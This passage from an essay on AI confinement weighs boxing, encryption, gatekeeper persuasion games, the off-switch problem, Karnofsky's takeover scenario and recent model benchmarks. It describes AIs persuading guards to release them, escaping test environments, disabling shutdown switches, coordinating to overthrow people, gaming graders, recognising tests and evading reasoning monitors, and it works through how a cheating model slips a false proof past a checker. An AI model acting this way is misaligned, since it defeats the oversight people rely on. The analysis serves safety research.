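Speed is a more immediate problem. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) estimates that homomorphic encryption slows computation by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, so an hour's work would take between six weeks and 114 years. That may rule out the method for real systems, but it doesn't affect the argument about the ideal case.

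A more basic objection is that the box must eventually release an answer. Christiano's original plan was to ask the machine for a new AI that an automatic test could certify as friendly. Critics in the comments doubted that anyone could write such a test before knowing how to build a friendly AI directly. Christiano agreed that the plan's weak point was the test rather than the quarantine.

The case for confinement is stronger when a problem has a single answer that a program can check, such as the prime factors of a large number. The machine can then give only the right answer or none. If a problem has 1,024 valid answers, the machine can choose which one people see, which gives it ten bits of influence. For a mathematical conjecture, the box could contain a proof checker and release only one bit, showing whether the machine had found a valid proof. If it had, mathematicians would learn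 that the conjecture was true without reading anything the machine had written.

But people usually want to read more than that, and encryption can't protect them from a text they have decrypted to read. One commenter suggested having the machine write a textbook on how to build a friendly AI. Christiano replied that he would be very afraid to give the machine such a powerful channel.

### The human reader

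If people can read the machine's answers, whether it gets out depends on how well its words can persuade a careful person. The best-known evidence comes from informal games in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and someone else played its gatekeeper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that each gatekeeper stood to win $10 for keeping him in, and that he persuaded three out of five to let him out.

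This is weak evidence, because the results of five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing terrible would happen if they gave in. A real guard would have much more to lose, but would also face a much better persuader. The games do show that some people who expect to resist an argument give in to it. The persuasion experiments described earlier measured small changes in opinions and donations, not whether a trained guard would break a rule.

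People can depend less on one guard's judgement by giving the person who reads the system's answers no power to release it, or by requiring several people to agree. These measures help against a direct request for release, but not against a flawed design that everyone believes is a cure. To guard against that, people would have to decide beforehand which answers they are willing to act on, and this would again limit the system to a short list of answers.

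### Unknown physics

The room might also fail to contain the system. Cohen and colleagues design it to block every known way for information to travel, but a superintelligence might discover another. That would be an example of Arbital's strong uncontainability, described earlier.

The risk that a machine in a sealed room could escape by discovering new laws of nature seems small, because its only laboratory is its own hardware, and physicists have searched for new effects with far more sensitive equipment. It is more likely to find an overlooked consequence of known physics, since a computer has many side effects that its designers never intended. Encryption would help with both, because a signal that depends only on encrypted data is useless to the machine, whatever carries it. But nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a room has an undiscovered way out.

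*New website*, a post on a cryptography blog, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI and other companies got out of their test environments in 2026. Failures like these show that people make mistakes when they build enclosures, but they don't show that a secure enclosure is impossible. An enclosure that held today's agents for years might still have a fault that only a cleverer machine would find.

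## Whether the ideal case is a guide to real AI

Nobody knows how clever a machine would have to be to find the last remaining fault in an enclosure. One response is to design for the ideal problem-solver, because whatever is safe against it is also safe against every weaker machine. Another is to study existing systems and treat the ideal as a distraction. The two approaches favour different safeguards.

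### Designing for the strongest attacker

Cryptographers take the first approach. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern designers also assume that the attacker can read, block and alter every message on the network, and can get messages of his own choosing encrypted. Few real attackers can do all this. But a designer who relied on keeping the cipher's design secret would have to replace the cipher every time the design leaked.

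Ciphers rely on the assumption that some computations would take an attacker too long, which can turn out to be false. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed claim about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain hard problems. Even if experts confirm the disproof, it won't break a cipher by itself.

### The omnipotence test

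Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, applies a similar standard to the AI's design. Suppose the program suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do harm, only ignorance or weakness is holding it back, and he thinks its designers should treat this as a bug. He compares it to code that would blow up a rocket if four planets lined up. NASA would fix the code even if the planets weren't due to line up for a century, because the fault reveals a more general mistake.

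The test is more demanding than designing for the ideal problem-solver, whose evidence and means are limited. But to pass, a program only has to fail safely, not use its new powers well. Suppose programmers plan to press a pause button if they see a sudden gain in an AI's abilities. The plan fails if the gain takes a second and the programmers need a minute to respond. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself detect any ability that nobody has approved, and stop until somebody approves it. He also prefers a list of permitted kinds of plan to a list of forbidden ones. With a list of permitted kinds, a machine that discovers a thousand new options will leave them alone until people have considered them.

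The test is a special case of the rule in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If designers don't want an AI to use the internet, they should first try to build one that wouldn't use it even when connected, and then disconnect it anyway. Similarly, a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but it is designed to keep the core from melting in the first place. By this standard, a machine that searches for a way out of its box is already a design failure, even if it finds none, because people can't be sure they have thought of everything it might try.

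The principle is hard to implement. Suppose a machine scores 1 for fetching coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch. If the designers also award 1 for shutting down on request, the machine no longer gains by disabling the switch, but it has no reason to keep the switch working either. If they award more than 1 for shutting down, it will try to get someone to press the switch. Arbital describes several fixes that solve one problem but create another in this way, and calls implementing the principle a major open problem.

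The test can also reject designs that are safe in practice. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, has no incentive to influence the outside world as long as the room holds. If it could suddenly act through the walls, it might gain by keeping the operator inside. That counts as a bug under the strict test, even though the agent would be harmless in a room that holds. Yudkowsky accepts such rooms as a second line of defence. For that purpose, he allows estimates of what a machine could realistically do and suggests precautions such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

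### When the standard is too high

Only some safeguards look worthless against an ideal opponent, though a common complaint is that they all do. A guard who watches for suspicious behaviour may be no use against a machine that knows what he will find suspicious. But a fair coin, a one-time pad and a limit on the length of answers work just as well against the ideal as against anyone else. Reasoning about the ideal separates these safeguards from those that depend on the machine's weaknesses. It doesn't show how much the weaker kind is worth against a real machine, so a safeguard that fails against the ideal may still be worth using.

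Claims about an ideally clever machine can also become impossible to test. Someone who says that a clever enough machine would escape from any room can explain any failure by saying the machine wasn't clever enough. To make the claim testable, we can ask which action would get the machine out, and what evidence would lead it to choose that action. If nobody can answer, the claim depends on the chance that the room has an undiscovered way out. That chance may be real, but it depends on the room, so calling the machine cleverer doesn't raise it.

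*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) argues that complete generality is not feasible, because a system that concentrates finite resources on some tasks will outperform one that spreads them over infinitely many. It therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's measure as a goal for research. That is a reasonable criticism of a goal, but a limiting case, like the frictionless plane, can be useful even if nothing reaches it. The advantage of specialists also doesn't protect people, since a machine could outperform us at everything we care about and still be useless at most other tasks.

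### Danger below the limit

A proof that an ideally clever machine can't exist would not be very reassuring if much weaker machines could do the same damage. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that machines no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. His argument relies on the assumption that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Using researcher Ajeya Cotra's framework, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

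Round figures show how such a large number arises. If training takes $10^{30}$ operations, and one copy needs $10^{14}$ operations a second for the $3.15\times10^7$ seconds in a year, the number of copies is

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times3.15\times10^{7}}\approx3.2\times10^{8}.$$

Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the copies, because they might recruit human allies to rent property and equipment for them, or deceive a company into believing they were still doing their jobs. He doubts that a balance of power between companies or governments would help if the AIs all sided with one another. He expects warning signs, but points out that revolutions also have them and can still break out quickly.

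Karnofsky asks readers to assume that the machines want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it. His argument is about what such machines could do, not whether anyone will build them. Their large numbers can also be a weakness, because copies of one program share its blind spots. Every copy of the original KataGo misjudged the same rings of stones, so one trick could beat them all. People facing hostile machines would have to find such a trick in time. Karnofsky's argument doesn't need an ideal mind, as Christiano's point about efficiency would lead us to expect.

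### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more hopeful conclusion from the gap between intelligence and its effects. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They prefer to separate capability from power, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports, and they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. People owe their power more to tools than to raw intelligence, so a very capable machine could have little power if people restricted its tools. The controls in *AI as Normal Technology* include least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions it needs, and circuit breakers, which stop a system when something goes wrong.

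Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay up to £500 a day in invoices and requires a manager's signature for anything more. If the payment system enforces the limit, the agent can't lose more than £500 a day without a signature, however clever it is. Narayanan and Kapoor want to move the discussion away from superintelligence, but this control would work against a superintelligent agent too. The danger is that the agent might persuade the manager to sign.

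*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the slow spread of AI is weak evidence that it is a normal technology, since a technology can arrive gradually and still be unlike any earlier tool. Limits on an AI's power also last only as long as people keep them. If a company lets an AI agent spend up to £500 a day and it does this well, the company has a reason to raise the limit to £5,000.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes building superhuman ability as a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, instead of a single agent with broad aims. A translation service might know more about the world than any person and still only translate. It could pass Yudkowsky's test, because knowing everything would just improve its translations. Drexler acknowledges that competition might favour advisers whose messages appeal to clients for the wrong reasons, and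 that people could use the services to build dangerous agents. Companies have also gone beyond narrow services. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes general systems that OpenAI sells for long assignments in fields such as finance and law.

Another hope is that defenders will have AI as well. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed podcast interviews in *Why They Disagree* and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes. One optimist, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expects people to have AI assistants that are at least as clever as any AI trying to persuade them and that will block its messages like a spam filter. Yampolskiy, a pessimist, argues that people would get no second chance after an existential failure. LeCun's defence could work even against a very clever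 attacker, as long as the assistants stay loyal to their owners, which they don't in Karnofsky's scenario.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer such hopes by arguing that a machine doesn't have to be perfect if it is far enough ahead. They compare people facing a superintelligence to Aztecs who saw Spanish ships arrive and had no way to imagine guns. But Hernán Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of his opponents. His victory fits Karnofsky's warning about human allies better than the claim that a gap in knowledge is enough. The lead a machine needs also depends on the contest. Where people already perform close to the best possible level, even a much greater intelligence would gain little.

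### Where current systems stand

Chinook plays checkers perfectly, and the best chess programs are at least efficient relative to people. General AI systems, which can attempt almost any task on a computer, don't have a single place on this scale.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model of that name had scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. The Next Web (2026) reports that it scored 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical work at a computer's command line. The research group Epoch AI compares models across many tests, with separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the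 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

Unsolved problems are much harder. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

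By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in the large collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. GPT-6 Astra had therefore missed at least 15 problems that people or existing AI systems could solve, although even an ideal problem-solver might need more than $300 of computing for some of them. Its score of two doesn't show that it was worse than people, because nobody had solved any of the 68 when the test began. Writing proofs in Lean adds to the difficulty. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

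Newer systems are still uneven. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2. But Hong tested both models and four others in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

According to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK, GPT-6.2 Astra was given a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets and reports five times, and it answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly every time. If every question were equally hard and errors were independent, it would be right about 91 percent of the time on any single attempt, because $0.91^5\approx0.625$. A report that needed ten such answers would then be free of errors about 39 percent of the time.

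These systems can do some mathematics that no person had managed, but they are not efficient in general. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He adds that it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward. A user who knows this can predict some of its mistakes, which nobody could do with an efficient system.

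### Arguments that uneven ability breaks

GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an AI can be good at hacking without reliably understanding what its users want. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI rates the model at its Critical level for cybersecurity, yet by his account it often misunderstands what users want. Someone who imagines a perfect machine might miss this possibility, and expect a machine clever enough to break into a power station to understand that its owner doesn't want it to.

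Assuming perfection can also make people too pessimistic. An ideal machine would never attempt an escape that it could have known would fail, so people might get no warning before it succeeded. An uneven machine may bungle several attempts first, and people can learn from those, as they can from the escapes of 2026.

Other arguments assume that machines have human-like weaknesses. A person who can't add is very unlikely to know calculus, because people learn addition first. Machines don't acquire skills in that order, so a machine that fails an easy task may still be able to do a hard one. Goldfeder and colleagues make the related point that we call Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, good at chess because we compare him with other people, even though he is not good compared with a computer.

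A machine's strengths and weaknesses also change from one version to the next. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on high-level biology tests, although it and its smaller counterpart are the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity. A safeguard that relies on a particular weakness therefore needs new tests for each model. Even these tests may be misleading, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

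### A proof checker against three machines

Epoch AI's Erdős test guards against false proofs with a program called Comparator, which accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the official statement from permitted axioms. The model works in a sealed container with no network connection, and Comparator runs in another. Epoch AI still has to trust Comparator, its sandbox and Lean's kernel, any of which could have a flaw.

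To see how well this would work against a machine that wanted credit for a false proof, suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the system has a flaw the machine could exploit. This consists of a 1.5 percent chance of a flaw that a skilled human team could find and a 0.5 percent chance of one that no human team could find. All figures in this example are invented. The table shows the risk that a false proof gets through before and after a skilled team repairs every flaw it can find.

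| Machine | Risk before repairs | Risk after repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2% | 0.5% |
| Efficient relative to the team | 1.5% to 2% | 0 to 0.5% |
| Uneven | 0 to 2% | 0 to 0.5% |

The ideal machine has all the relevant code, so it finds any flaw that exists. The efficient machine may miss flaws that the team couldn't find, but it can't be relied on to miss one that the team could find, because that would be an error the team could correct. The uneven machine might overlook a flaw that a student would notice, or find one that no team could. After the repairs, 0.5 percent is an upper limit for every machine, so nobody has to know how clever the machine is.

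Repeated attempts make the uneven machine more dangerous. If a flaw exists and the machine has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploiting it on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 5,000 attempts succeeds is

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx0.993.$$

With enough copies or enough time, a mediocre cheat is therefore almost as dangerous as an ideal one, unless people notice its failures. Epoch keeps transcripts of the models' attempts, including their reasoning and the code they ran. Suppose reviewers catch each failed attempt to cheat with probability 1 percent, and then stop the machine for good. Let $r$ be its chance of success per attempt and $d$ the chance that reviewers catch a failure. The probability that it succeeds before they catch it is

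$$\frac{r}{r+(1-r)d}=\frac{0.001}{0.001+0.999\times0.01}\approx0.09.$$

If a flaw exists, reviewing the transcripts therefore cuts the risk from 99 percent to 9 percent. It would do nothing against the ideal machine, which would succeed on its first attempt or never try. It would also do little against an uneven machine that hid its intentions well. If reviewers caught only one failure in 10,000, the risk would rise back to about 90 percent. Mowshowitz reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was already better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
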